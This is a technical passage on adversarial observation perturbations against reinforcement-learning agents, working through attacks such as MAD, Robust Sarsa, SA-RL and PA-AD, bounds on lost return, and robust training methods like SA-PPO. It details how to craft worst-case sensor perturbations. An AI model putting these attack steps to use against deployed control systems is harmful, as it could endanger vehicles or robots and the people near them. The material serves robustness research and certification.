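| Guarantee for every single action | Largest log-ratio | Infinite for unclipped Gaussians with shifted means |

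## Finding the perturbation that moves the policy most

The divergence that an attack causes depends on which false observation the agent receives. To know how exposed the agent is in state s, one needs the largest value over the perturbation set:

D(s) = max KL(π(·|s)‖π(·|ŝ)) over all ŝ in B(s).

Researchers call this problem the inner maximisation, because robust training nests it inside an outer problem, where the designer adjusts the policy to make D(s) small. An attacker can solve the same problem at every tick to decide what to show the agent. For a neural network, an exact solution usually takes too much computation, so both the designer and the attacker approximate it. These approximations are easiest to judge on a case where the exact answer is known.

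### A linear policy solved by hand

Suppose a steering policy takes two sensor readings, s₁ and s₂, and draws its command from a Gaussian with mean 3s₁ − s₂ and σ = 0.2. The attacker may change each reading by up to ε = 0.05. Changes of δ₁ and δ₂ move the mean by 3δ₁ − δ₂, which is largest at δ₁ = 0.05 and δ₂ = −0.05. The shift is then 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.2, and the divergence is 0.2²/(2 × 0.2²) = 0.5 nats. For any linear policy whose action is a single number, the largest shift in the mean is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

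The opposite perturbation, δ₁ = −0.05 and δ₂ = 0.05, moves the mean by −0.2 and also gives 0.5 nats. The two perturbations turn the car in opposite directions, but they are equally good solutions to the inner maximisation.

Random noise moves the policy much less than the worst perturbation does. If each reading changes by a random amount, uniform between −0.05 and 0.05, the divergence averages 0.104 nats, about a fifth of the maximum. With n readings of equal weight, the worst perturbation produces 3n times the average divergence of such noise, because random changes mostly cancel while the attacker's changes all add up. Humanoid, a common simulated test robot, has 376 state dimensions. For a linear policy with that many equally weighted readings, the factor would be 1,128. An agent that copes well with random noise may therefore still be very vulnerable to an attacker.

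### Why gradient ascent fails at the start

Gradient ascent, the obvious method for a neural network, never moves if it starts at the true observation. Each step follows the direction in which the divergence rises fastest, but the divergence is zero at ŝ = s and never negative, so the true observation is a minimum and the gradient there is zero. In the linear example, the gradient is the current mean shift divided by σ², times (3, −1), so the gradient is zero until the mean shifts.

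Attacks on deep Q-networks mostly avoid this difficulty. Zhang and colleagues turn the network's action values into probabilities with a softmax and search for an observation that lowers the probability of the preferred action. Because that probability starts below 1, the gradient is usually nonzero at the first step. Ten steps, with no pixel changing by more than 1/255 of its range, lowered an undefended agent's score in the video game Pong from 21, the best possible, to −21, the worst.

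For the divergence itself, the simplest remedy is to start the search elsewhere in B(s). Suppose the search on the linear policy starts at the random point (0.01, 0.01), where the mean shift is 0.02 and the divergence is 0.005 nats. The gradient now points along (3, −1). When B(s) limits each reading separately, searches commonly use only the signs of the gradient, so a step of size 0.02 adds 0.02 to the first change and subtracts 0.02 from the second. The first step reaches (0.03, −0.01), with a divergence of 0.125 nats, and the second reaches (0.05, −0.03), with 0.405 nats. The third step would take the first change to 0.07, outside B(s), so the program sets it back to 0.05, a correction called projection. The search ends at (0.05, −0.05) with the full 0.5 nats.

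Zhang and colleagues instead use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds random noise to every step:

ŝ ← proj(ŝ + η · gradient + √(2η/β) · ξ).

Here η is the step size, ξ is standard Gaussian noise, β is an inverse temperature (a larger β means less noise), and proj projects the result back into B(s). The search can start at the true observation because the noise immediately moves it away. Later noise can move it out of a shallow local maximum.

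Two details in the paper could mislead someone reimplementing this method. The update in the optimisation appendix subtracts the gradient, which would reduce the divergence, but the separate listing of the attack has the right sign. The paper also sets β to 10⁻⁵. The formula treats β as an inverse temperature, which at this value would make the noise thousands of times larger than typical gradients, so 10⁻⁵ is presumably the temperature itself.

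In training, Zhang and colleagues run ten SGLD steps of size ε/10 for PPO. When only the signs count, the noise alone decides the first step, and the search can then fall slightly short of the maximum even for a linear policy. If the first step raises both readings by 0.005, the remaining nine bring the change in the first reading to 0.05 but the change in the second only to −0.04. The search ends with a shift of 0.19 and finds 0.451 nats instead of 0.5.

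### The most sensitive direction

A second-order method doesn't need a slope, because it uses the curvature of the divergence at the true observation. Let J be the matrix that gives the change in each action's mean for a small change in each reading. For a Gaussian policy with a fixed covariance Σ, a small perturbation δ produces a divergence of about

½ δᵀFδ, where F = JᵀΣ⁻¹J.

F is the Fisher information of the action distribution, with the sensor readings as its parameters. For a discrete policy, J contains the derivatives of the action scores with respect to the sensor readings, and diag(p) − ppᵀ replaces Σ⁻¹, where p is the vector of action probabilities.

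In the linear example, J is (3, −1) and F has the rows (225, −75) and (−75, 25). The largest eigenvalue of F is 250, in the direction (3, −1), and the other is zero, in the direction (1, 3), so raising s₁ by 0.01 and s₂ by 0.03 does not change the steering command. If B(s) allowed any perturbation of total length 0.05, the worst would lie along (3, −1) and give ½ × 250 × 0.05² = 0.3125 nats. Since B(s) instead limits each reading separately, the attacker changes each one by the maximum allowed, matching the signs of (3, −1), and again reaches 0.5 nats. With several action dimensions, this sign rule can miss the worst corner of B(s), but it is still a good starting point for the search.

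A program can find the direction by repeatedly multiplying a random vector by F and rescaling the result, without writing out F itself. Multiplying (1, 1) by F gives (150, −50), which already points along (3, −1). Larger matrices take more rounds. Zhang and colleagues decided against second-order methods because of the computation they require.

The approximation describes the policy only near the true observation. Suppose another policy has a single reading, and a change of x in that reading moves the mean by 20 · max(0, x − 0.04). The mean does not move until x exceeds 0.04, but at x = 0.05 it has moved by 0.2 and the divergence is 0.5 nats. F is zero at the true observation, so the approximation predicts no divergence for any x. A gradient search that starts at a random point between −0.05 and 0.05 has a one in ten chance of starting above 0.04. If it starts below 0.04, the gradient is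 zero and the search finds no divergence. Twenty random starts find the worst perturbation with a probability of 88 per cent.

### Bounding the divergence from above

Any divergence that a search finds is a lower bound on D(s), because a better search might find a larger one. An upper bound requires propagating all of B(s) through the network at once.

The version that needs the least computation, interval bound propagation, tracks the lowest and highest value that each unit can take. In the last example, x − 0.04 lies between −0.09 and 0.01, so max(0, x − 0.04) lies between 0 and 0.01 and the mean moves by at most 0.2. This gives a bound of 0.5 nats, which equals the true maximum, although most single searches would have returned zero.

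Interval propagation can also give a bound far above the true D(s). Suppose two units both compute max(0, x), and the network multiplies one by 20 and the other by −20 before adding them. The two terms always cancel, so the true D(s) is zero. Interval propagation bounds each unit separately, between 0 and 0.05, so it allows the mean to move by up to 1 in either direction. With σ = 0.2, the resulting bound is 12.5 nats.

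Intervals are the crudest form of a more general method, convex relaxation. The bends in a network's activation functions make it hard to optimise over, so a relaxation replaces each bend with a convex region that contains it. For max(0, x) with x between −0.05 and 0.05, a common choice is the triangle between the function's graph and the straight line joining its ends, so at x = 0 the unit may output anything from 0 to 0.025. The relaxed network allows every output the real one can produce, as well as others, so its largest divergence is never below the true maximum. A program can bound this largest divergence efficiently.

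Tighter relaxations take more computation. Zhang and colleagues estimate that interval propagation takes about two extra passes through the network, while the most computationally demanding relaxations take orders of magnitude more computation than a single pass. In training they use an intermediate scheme that can take as little as three times as long as one pass. The approach is still in use, for example by Andam and colleagues, who use the same software library, auto_LiRPA, to compute a lower and an upper limit for each output of the policy network.

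The true worst case lies between the two bounds, so a low upper bound shows that the attack can't move the policy far, and a high lower bound shows that it can. If the search finds 0.02 nats and the relaxation gives an upper bound of 12, the policy could still be either sensitive or insensitive. More random starts may raise the lower bound, and a tighter relaxation or splitting B(s) into smaller pieces may reduce the upper one. In the example of the two cancelling units, splitting at x = 0 makes each unit linear on either side, so a relaxation that uses straight-line bounds gives the correct answer of zero.

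The upper bounds tend to be useless for undefended agents. Zhang and colleagues computed them for PPO agents in three tasks from the physics simulator MuJoCo, and got 32.16 nats for Hopper (a one-legged robot), 31.56 for Walker2d (a two-legged one) and 925,140 for Humanoid. Pinsker's inequality gives no useful limit on total variation once the divergence reaches 2 nats, so none of these bounds rules out a complete change of behaviour. They also don't prove that such a change is possible, since much of the figure for Humanoid may be slack that builds up from layer to layer, so an actual attack is needed to show that the agents are vulnerable.

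### The largest divergence and the greatest harm

Zhang and colleagues introduced the maximal action difference (MAD) attack in 2020. At every time step, the attack uses SGLD to solve the inner maximisation and shows the agent the resulting perturbed observation. It requires the policy's weights but no information about rewards.

Their other attack, Robust Sarsa, does use rewards. The attacker first watches the agent act without interfering and learns its action-value function Q(s,a) with Sarsa, a standard method that adjusts Q(s,a) towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the next state and action. An extra training term keeps Q from changing sharply when the action changes slightly, since sharp changes would steer the attack in meaningless directions. The attacker then looks for the false observation ŝ that minimises Q(s, π(ŝ)), the value of taking, in the true state s,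 the action the agent chooses when shown ŝ.

An older attack used the value function from the agent's own training. The only value function PPO learns is V(s), and minimising V(ŝ) finds an observation of a bad state rather than one that makes the agent act badly. In Hopper, the agent scored 1,799 points under this attack, more than under either of the new ones.

The next table gives average rewards over 50 episodes for undefended PPO agents.

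| Task | ε | No attack | Random noise | MAD | Robust Sarsa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,168 | 2,915 | 1,505 | 779 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,620 | 4,480 | 4,469 | 914 |
| Humanoid | 0.075 | 5,271 | 5,648 | 1,140 | 1,036 |

In Walker2d, MAD reduced the agent's reward by 3 per cent, hardly more than random noise did, while Robust Sarsa reduced it by 80 per cent with the same ε. In Humanoid, the two attacks' results are too close to rank, given standard deviations of 535 and 420 between episodes. Without its smoothing term, the Sarsa attack did far less damage in Walker2d (2,225 points) but more in Humanoid (716 points).

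A perturbation can cause a large divergence but little harm, because the divergence does not depend on which actions are good. In the car example from the first section, the false reading that lowers the probability of braking from 0.9 to 0.7 causes a divergence of 0.116 nats and cuts the expected return from 2.5 to −2.5. A reading that raised the probability to 0.99 would cause a divergence of 0.144 nats, so an attacker who maximises KL(clean‖attacked) would prefer it, even though it would raise the expected return to 4.75.

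An attack that uses a value function isn't always stronger. Against undefended DDPG agents, MAD did more damage than Robust Sarsa in Reacher, a robot arm, and in Ant, a four-legged robot, where it cut the reward to 180, compared with 336 under Robust Sarsa. On the inverted pendulum, MAD had no effect, while Robust Sarsa cut the reward from 1,000 to 92. Robust Sarsa depends on a good estimate of the value function Q, which MAD doesn't need.

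An attacker without the policy's weights can still maximise a divergence. In the snooping attack, which the same group included in its later tests, the attacker trains an imitation of the agent on records of its behaviour, then runs MAD on the imitation and shows the resulting observations to the real agent. Against undefended PPO agents, this attack roughly matched MAD in two of four tasks and was clearly weaker in the other two.

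### Attackers that plan ahead

MAD and Robust Sarsa choose each false observation separately. Robust Sarsa accounts for the future, but its Q comes from an agent that nobody is attacking, so it leaves out any interference after the current step. Suppose the car can take an inland road or an equally fast road along a cliff, and drives both perfectly when left alone. Q is then the same for both roads, so Robust Sarsa does not favor sending the car to the cliff, even though an attacker who plans to interfere again could do more damage there.

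Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, train an attacker that can plan in this way, using a method that later work calls SA-RL. A fixed agent and its environment together form a Markov decision process for the attacker, in which the state is s, the action is the false observation ŝ, and the reward is the negative of the agent's reward. The best policy in this process is the most damaging attack that B(s) permits. The attacker approximates this policy with a neural network that proposes a change to the observation. The program clips the change to fit B(s), the agent acts on the result, and PPO adjusts the network to lower the agent's return over the whole episode.

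The method needs to run the agent many times, but it doesn't need the agent's weights and never computes a divergence. Its results on undefended PPO agents, again averaged over 50 episodes, are below.

| Task | ε | No attack | MAD | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,167 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,472 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5,687 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 |
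| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7,117 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 |

The negative rewards mean that the robots ran the wrong way, whereas Robust Sarsa had only brought them nearly to a halt. The comparison somewhat favours the learned attacks, because the figures for Robust Sarsa and SA-RL are the lowest from many trained versions of each. The Walker2d agent also differs from the one in the 2020 table. MAD cut its reward by more than a third, compared with 3 per cent for the earlier agent. The gap between the harm done by maximising divergence and the greatest harm therefore varies between agents, even when the task and the training method are the same.

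SA-RL takes a lot of computation when observations are images, because the attacker's network has to choose a value for every pixel. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, reduce the problem by planning over action probabilities. In their attack, PA-AD, a "director" learns by reinforcement which direction to move the agent's action distribution, and an "actor", which doesn't learn, computes the false observation that moves it that way. An Atari game has at most 18 actions, so the director chooses at most 18 numbers instead of a whole image. In the steering example, the director would only have to choose between left and right, the one choice that the divergence doesn't determine.

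Sun and colleagues justify this division of labour by proving that, in the set of all attacked policies that the allowed perturbations can produce, at least one of the most damaging lies on the outer edge. There, no allowed perturbation could move the policy further in the same direction. So if the director finds the right direction, the actor can produce the worst attack by pushing the policy as far as possible that way. MAD also pushes the policy as far as it can, but in whichever direction allows the largest divergence.

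In Sun and colleagues' experiments on Atari games and MuJoCo tasks, PA-AD did more damage than earlier attacks. Unlike SA-RL, PA-AD requires the agent's weights, because its actor has to compute how the policy responds to each change in the observation. Both methods would find the strongest attack if their learning were perfect. Their learning is approximate, so the damage they cause is a lower bound on the damage an attacker could do.

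## From divergence to a bound on lost reward

Running an attack shows how much reward an agent loses to that one attacker, but bounding the loss to any attacker inside the perturbation set requires a proof. The usual proof converts the distance between the clean and attacked action distributions into a bound on lost return.

A small example makes it possible to check each step by hand. A car drives along a mountain road with a discount factor of γ = 0.5. At each step it either stays on the road, which pays 1, or leaves it, which pays −1 at that step and at every later one. The clean policy always stays, so its return is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. The attacker shows the car an off-road reading, for which the policy gives "stay" a probability of only 0.99. The return V̂ under attack then satisfies

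V̂ = 0.99 × (1 + 0.5 V̂) + 0.01 × (−2),

which gives V̂ = 0.97/0.505 = 1.9208. The attack costs the car 0.0792. The total variation distance between its clean and attacked action distributions is 0.01 on the road. Off the road the attacker changes nothing, so the distance there is zero.

### The performance difference lemma

The advantage of an action, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), is how much better or worse the agent does by taking action a in state s and then following its policy, rather than following its policy throughout. On the road, V is 2. Staying has a Q of 2 and leaving has a Q of −2, so their advantages are 0 and −4. The average of the advantages, weighted by the policy's own probabilities, is always zero.

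The lemma comes from Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, who used it to study how to improve a policy safely. It holds for any two policies, so it also applies when an attacker produces the second one. Write π̂ for the attacked policy and J for the expected return from the start. Then

J(π̂) − J(π) = 1/(1 − γ) · average of A(s,a),

where A is the advantage under the clean policy, but the actions and states in the average are those of the attacked agent. The average weights each state by the attacked agent's discounted state distribution,

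d(s) = (1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(sₜ = s),

which is the share of its time that the agent spends in s when later steps count for less. The factor 1/(1 − γ) is the total weight of all steps.

The proof starts with the attacked agent's return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, and adds γᵗ⁺¹V(sₜ₊₁) − γᵗV(sₜ) at each step t. The added terms cancel between consecutive steps, leaving only −V(s₀). The return minus V(s₀) is therefore the sum over all steps of γᵗ(rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)), where the expected value of the expression in parentheses is the advantage of the action taken at step t.

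In the example, the attacked car spends 0.9901 of its discounted time on the road, where its average advantage is 0.01 × (−4) = −0.04. The lemma gives 2 × 0.9901 × (−0.04) = −0.0792, which matches the direct calculation.

Kakade and Langford multiply all values by 1 − γ, so that no value exceeds the largest reward. The lemma looks the same in their notation, but anyone who uses a number from their paper with unscaled values has to divide it by 1 − γ first.

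The lemma is exact but awkward for a defender to use, because it depends on the states that the attacked agent visits. A defender usually has records of the clean agent, and the attack may lead the agent to states that those records don't contain.

### Using the clean agent's states

An attack lowers the return in two ways. The agent takes worse actions in the states it would have visited anyway, and those actions lead it into other states. Records of the clean agent are enough to estimate the first effect. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) proves a limit on the second. If T is the total variation distance between the clean and attacked policies, averaged over the clean agent's states, then the absolute differences between their discounted state distributions sum to at most 2γT/(1 − γ).

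For the car, T is 0.01 and the limit is 0.02. The share of time the car spends on the road falls from 1 to 0.9901 and the off-road share rises by the same amount, so the actual sum of absolute differences is 0.0198.

Their main theorem combines the two effects and lets the user choose a guess f(s) at the value of each state. The guess replaces the reward by δ(s,a), the average of R(s,a,s′) + γf(s′) − f(s) over next states s′. Let G be the amount by which the attack lowers the average δ of the agent's actions, measured on the clean agent's states. Let ε be the largest absolute value, over all states, of the attacked policy's average δ. The theorem then states that the loss J(π) − J(π̂) differs from G/(1 − γ) by at most

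2γεT/(1 − γ)².

The quality of the guess determines how precise this is. For the car on the mountain road, three guesses give the following results.

| Guess f | Estimated loss | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Zero in every state | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Value function of the clean policy | 0.08 | 0.0016 |
| Value function of the attacked policy | 0.0792 | 0 |

Achiam and colleagues point out that the last guess always makes the theorem exact, but computing that value function for every candidate policy takes too much work. The clean policy's value function is more practical because many training methods already estimate it. A guess of zero requires only a limit on the size of the rewards, and it leads to the bound that appears most often in work on robust agents.

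### Where the constant comes from

Let Rmax be the largest absolute reward. With f = 0, δ is simply the expected reward. The attack lowers its average in a state by at most Rmax times the sum of the absolute differences in action probability, which is twice the total variation distance. So G is at most 2·Rmax·T, and ε is at most Rmax. Adding the estimate and its margin gives

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ 2·Rmax·T · [1/(1 − γ) + γ/(1 − γ)²] = 2·Rmax/(1 − γ)² · T.

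The last step holds because 1/(1 − γ) equals (1 − γ)/(1 − γ)², so the numerators add up to 1. For the car the bound is 8 × 0.01 = 0.08, just above the true loss of 0.0792.

A shorter derivation gives the same constant. Apply the performance difference lemma with the two policies exchanged, so that it uses the clean agent's states and the attacked policy's Q. The loss is then 1/(1 − γ) times the average, over the clean agent's states, of

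Σₐ (π(a|s) − π̂(a|s)) · Q̂(s,a).

This sum is at most the total variation distance in s multiplied by the gap between the highest and lowest Q̂ in that state. Every return lies between −Rmax/(1 − γ) and Rmax/(1 − γ), so the gap is at most 2·Rmax/(1 − γ).

The factor 1/(1 − γ) is squared because one copy counts the decisions that the attack can influence and the other covers the most reward that a single wrong decision can lose. If no reward is negative, the gap is at most Rmax/(1 − γ) and the bound halves. In general, the difference between the highest and lowest reward can replace 2·Rmax, which can tighten the bound.

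The bound covers attackers who wait for a good moment or react to the agent's earlier actions. When the agent is fixed, the attacker faces an ordinary MDP, as in the planning attacks of the previous section, and in an MDP no strategy that uses memory does better than the best fixed rule.

### The missing factor in the 2020 bound

Theorem 5 in Zhang and colleagues' paper on state-adversarial MDPs has a smaller constant,

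2·[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²]·Rmax.

It multiplies this by the largest total variation distance that an allowed perturbation can cause in any state. In September 2026, Andam and colleagues traced the difference to the proof, which quotes the theorem from *Constrained Policy Optimization* but omits the factor 1/(1 − γ) from the theorem's first term. The constant should be 2·Rmax/(1 − γ)².

The mountain road example, which comes from neither paper, shows that the correction matters. At γ = 0.5, the 2020 constant is 2 × (1 + 2) = 6, so with a distance of 0.01 the theorem limits the loss to 0.060. The actual loss is 0.0792, which exceeds that limit but is within the corrected limit of 0.080.

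Of the 0.0792 loss, worse actions on the clean agent's states account for 0.04, and time spent off the road accounts for the other 0.0392. The first loss recurs at every step, and the factor 1/(1 − γ) adds it up. The 2020 bound omits that factor, so it allows 0.02 for the first loss, which is the amount for a single step, and 0.04 for the second.

No smaller constant would work for every environment. If the attack lowers the probability of staying by x, the loss on the mountain road is

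2x / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ + γx)),

which approaches 2x/(1 − γ)² as x shrinks. The corrected bound is therefore almost exact for weak attacks on this road.

The 2020 constant is 1 − γ + γ² times the correct one. The relative error is largest at γ = 0.5, the discount factor of this example, where the 2020 constant is 75 per cent of the correct one. At γ = 0.99 it is 99 per cent, and the two constants are 19,802 and 20,000 times Rmax. The correction hardly changes the constant at the discount factors common in practice, but the theorem is false without it.

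### From total variation to KL divergence

Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(KL/2), converts the bound from total variation to KL divergence. Pinsker first proved it with a worse constant, and Kullback, Csiszár and Kemperman independently proved the present form. The divergence here is in nats, so a figure in bits has to be multiplied by 0.693 first.

For the mountain road, KL(clean‖attacked) is 0.01005 nats, so Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation distance to 0.0709. The bound on the loss rises from 0.080 to 8 × 0.0709 = 0.567, about seven times the true loss. KL(attacked‖clean) is infinite and gives no limit, so it is better to use the smaller of the two divergences.

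How much the conversion loses depends on the policy.

| Clean → attacked | True total variation | Pinsker's limit |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) → (0.49, 0.51) | 0.01 | 0.0100 |
| Gaussian, mean shift 0.1, σ = 0.2 | 0.197 | 0.25 |
| (1, 0) → (0.99, 0.01) | 0.01 | 0.0709 |
| (1, 0) → (0.9999, 0.0001) | 0.0001 | 0.0071 |

The limit is almost exact for an undecided agent and about 25 per cent too high for small shifts of a Gaussian with fixed σ. It is least accurate for an agent that was certain of its action and now very occasionally takes another. There the divergence shrinks in proportion to the change in probability, but the limit shrinks only with the square root of that change, so an attack that is a hundred times weaker gets a limit only ten times lower.

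From 2 nats upwards, where Pinsker's limit is empty, the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality still applies:

TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL)).

The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality gives a tighter upper bound on total variation distance than Pinsker's once the divergence exceeds about 1.59 nats. The bound is 0.930 at 2 nats and 0.994 at 4.5 nats. It stays below 1 for any finite divergence, so the clean and attacked policies still have some actions in common.

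A total variation distance of 0.930 is little help in bounding the return. Two policies' returns cannot differ by more than 2·Rmax/(1 − γ), the gap between earning Rmax at every step and losing it at every step. The bound on lost return is below this trivial limit only if the total variation distance is less than 1 − γ. For a distance of 0.930, γ must be below 0.07, so rewards after the next one count for almost nothing.

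### Discount factors close to 1

Many agents train with a discount factor of about 0.99. The corrected bound is then 20,000·Rmax times the total variation distance, and the largest possible loss is 200·Rmax. Once the distance reaches 0.01, the bound is no lower than the largest possible loss, so it gives no information. In terms of KL divergence, this happens at 2(1 − γ)² = 0.0002 nats. A steering policy with σ = 0.2 reaches that divergence when its mean command shifts by 0.004, one fiftieth of σ.

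A useful guarantee requires an even smaller divergence. To prove that an agent with a clean return of 100·Rmax keeps at least 90 per cent of it, a designer needs a total variation distance of at most 0.0005 and a divergence of at most 5 × 10⁻⁷ nats.

The bound is just as loose in the setting it was developed for. In their experiments, Achiam and colleagues use γ = 0.995 and let each training update move the policy by 0.01 nats on average. With those settings, their bound allows an update to reduce the return by about 5,600 times ε, where ε is the largest absolute value, in any state, of the average advantage of the new policy's actions. The performance difference lemma alone limits the loss to ε/(1 − γ), or 200 times ε. They acknowledge that following the theory strictly would make the updates too small to be practical, so their algorithm limits the divergence directly instead.

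The bound is loose because it assumes that every wrong action could do as much harm as leaving the mountain road. In many tasks an agent can recover from an error. If no single action changes the later return by more than c, the short derivation gives a loss of at most cT/(1 − γ). With c = 3·Rmax, γ = 0.99 and T = 0.01, the limit is 3·Rmax instead of 200·Rmax. But c has to hold while the attack continues, since the derivation uses the attacked policy's Q. Establishing c requires knowledge of the environment that the divergence doesn't provide.

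### The maximum over states and the average

Zhang and colleagues base their theorem on the state where the attack changes the policy most. Andam and colleagues replace this maximum with an average over the clean agent's states, which is also what implementations compute. The two versions can differ greatly when only a few states matter.

Suppose γ is 0.99 and at each step the car has a one in a thousand chance of being at a dangerous junction. The clean car always brakes there and earns 1 at every step, so its return is 100. The attack lowers the probability of braking at the junction to 0.5 and changes nothing elsewhere. If the car fails to brake, it gets −1 at that step and every later one. The expected return falls to 90.5, a loss of 9.5.

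| Quantity used in the bound | Value | Limit on the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Average total variation | 0.0005 | 10 |
| Pinsker's limit in each state, then averaged | 0.00059 | 11.8 |
| Average KL(clean‖attacked), then Pinsker | 0.00069 nats | 372 |
| Largest total variation | 0.5 | 10,000 |

The loss can't exceed 200, so only the bounds in the first two rows rule anything out. The third row's bound is much looser than the second's because it averages the divergence before taking the square root. By Jensen's inequality, the square root of an average is at least as large as the average of the square roots, and the gap is wide when a single state contains all the divergence. When the divergence is known for each state, it is therefore better to take the square root before averaging.

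The average gives the better bound, but even a value as small as 0.0005 is compatible with an attack that reduces the car's return by almost a tenth. The same average could also come from tiny changes spread over a thousand harmless states, which might not reduce the return at all.

The average also depends on where episodes start. The limit of 10 applies to the return averaged over all starting states. A car that starts at the junction loses about 105, because it crashes immediately half the time. For that start, the junction makes up about 1.1 per cent of the discounted time instead of 0.1 per cent, and recalculating the average raises the bound to 110. The maximum over states needs no recalculation, because it limits the loss from every starting state.

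Estimating the average or maximum divergence from a sample is risky. A random sample of 1,000 visited states has a 37 per cent chance of containing no junction. Both estimates are then zero, although the attack is just as harmful.

During training, however, the available states come from an earlier version of the policy. Andam and colleagues prove that one can still average over those states by adding a second term, equal to twice the same constant times the average total variation distance between the old and new policies. In practice, they omit this term and rely on PPO to keep successive policies close.

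### Large divergences that cost nothing

Suppose a delivery robot can pass a pillar on the left or on the right, and both routes earn the same reward. The clean policy chooses left with probability 0.99, and the attack swaps the two probabilities. KL(clean‖attacked) is 4.50 nats and the total variation distance is 0.98, but the robot loses no reward.

Kakade and Langford write the average advantage in a form that shows why. In each state, it is the sum over actions of the change in probability times Q(s,a). If all actions have the same Q, the sum is zero because the changes in probability add up to zero. On the mountain road, by contrast, the attacker moved only 0.01 of the probability, but to an action worth 4 less, which reduced the car's return by about 4 per cent.

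The bound with Rmax can't distinguish these cases, because it assumes that the attacker always moves probability from the best possible outcome to the worst. The theorem can distinguish them if it uses the clean policy's value function as its guess. For the robot, both actions at the pillar have an advantage of zero, so the estimated loss and the margin of error are zero too. This version needs accurate advantages, however, and an agent's own estimates may be poor for actions it rarely takes.

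### A direction for training

Zhang and colleagues use their theorem to motivate penalising the divergence in training, and the corrected version supports that use equally well. The constant does not depend on the policy, so whatever its size, reducing the divergence reduces the upper limit on lost reward, which reaches zero when the divergence is zero.

Reducing the upper limit on lost reward does not always reduce the loss itself, so training that lowers the divergence everywhere will be partly wasted on harmless differences, such as the robot's at the pillar.

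To certify an agent with the bound, a designer would need an upper bound on the divergence, such as one from a convex relaxation, in every state the agent can reach. Divergences found by a search, or measured only in a sample of states, would not be enough. At γ = 0.99, the upper bound on the divergence would also have to stay below 0.0002 nats. For the undefended Hopper agent in the previous section, the relaxation gave 32.16 nats, about 160,000 times as much.

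The constant is also too large to be a good guide to how strong the penalty should be. Andam and colleagues note that earlier methods generally leave it out of the training objective, because it would give robustness so much weight that the agent would neglect its task.

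## Training an agent with the divergence as a penalty

The upper limit on lost return falls as the divergence falls, so a designer can train the agent to keep D(s) small, where D(s) is the largest divergence that an allowed perturbation can cause. Zhang and colleagues did this in 2020 for three common training methods and named the results SA-PPO, SA-DDPG and SA-DQN, where SA stands for "state-adversarial". Each method adds a divergence penalty, weighted by κ, to the usual training loss.

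### The SA-PPO training loop

PPO trains in rounds. SA-PPO keeps its structure and adds the third step, part of the fourth and the sixth.

1. The agent acts in the environment without any attack, and the program records 2,048 steps of states, actions and rewards.
2. The program computes the discounted return that followed each step, fits the value function V(s) to these returns, and estimates the advantage of every action taken.
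3. For each recorded state, it solves the inner maximisation. It either searches B(s) for the worst false observation with Langevin dynamics (SGLD) or computes an upper bound on D(s) by convex relaxation.
4. It adds κ times the average of these divergences to the PPO loss.
5. It lowers the total by gradient descent on the policy's weights, in ten passes over the recorded data.
6. It enlarges B(s) slightly for the next round. The radius ε grows steadily from zero to its target over the first three quarters of training and then stays there.

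The loss in the fourth step is

loss = −average of min(r·A, clip(r)·A) + κ · average of D(s).

Here r is the new policy's probability of the recorded action divided by the old policy's, A is the advantage, and the clip function keeps r between 0.8 and 1.2, so that changing the policy a lot in a single round gains little. The algorithm as printed in the paper omits the minus sign, and a program that followed it literally would make the agent prefer its worst actions. The printed update for SA-DDPG has a similar error, because it adds the gradients of value and penalty with the same sign.

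During this training, the agent acts on unaltered observations, and the method uses false observations only to compute the penalty. The method therefore needs no extra episodes, and an attack can't spoil the data from which the agent learns its task.

The linear steering policy from the discussion of perturbations, with mean command 3s₁ − s₂ and D(s) = 0.5 nats, shows how the penalty changes a network's weights. Suppose the weights 3 and −1 minimize the task loss, and changing either by x adds x²/2 to that loss. With κ = 8, the total loss is lowest when the weights are 2 and 0. D(s) is then 0.125 nats, and the agent no longer uses its second sensor. The largest shift depends on the sum of the weights' absolute values, so the penalty pushes both weights toward zero equally hard, and the smaller one gets there first.

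### Deterministic policies and Q-learning

In SA-DDPG, the policy network's loss is −Q(s, π(s)) plus κ times the largest distance between the action on the true observation and the action on a false one.

For Q-learning, the penalty protects the network's preferred action, a*. For each state, SA-DQN computes

max( largest value of Q(ŝ,a) − Q(ŝ,a*), −c ),

where the largest value runs over all ŝ in B(s) and all actions a other than a*, and c is a small positive constant. Suppose that on the true frame of a game "left" has a value of 5.0 and "fire" a value of 4.8, while on the worst false frame "left" has 4.9 and "fire" 5.0. The agent would then fire, and the penalty is 0.1. If further training puts "fire" at least c below "left" on every allowed frame, the penalty stays at −c and its gradient is zero.

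SA-DQN's penalty thus enforces a margin, and it has no further effect once the margin is wide enough. The action values can still change a lot from frame to frame, as long as the same action keeps the highest value. The penalties for PPO and DDPG have no such stopping point and keep pushing the agent to respond less to its observations.

### The experiments of 2020

Zhang and colleagues tested the three methods on six simulated robots and four Atari games. For the robots, they ran five attacks on each agent: random noise, the older attack that uses the agent's value function, MAD, Robust Sarsa, and a mixture of the last two. They averaged the return over 50 episodes for each attack and took the lowest average as the measure of robustness.

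They also trained agents on attacked episodes, a method called adversarial training that had worked for image classifiers. Each cell of the table gives the return without an attack, followed by the lowest of the five returns under attack.

| Task | ε | Undefended PPO | SA-PPO, Langevin search | SA-PPO, relaxation | PPO with half its training steps attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,168 / 733 | 3,523 / 1,403 | 3,704 / 1,224 | 174 / 42 |
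| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,620 / 914 | 4,912 / 2,468 | 4,487 / 2,076 | −11 / −12 |
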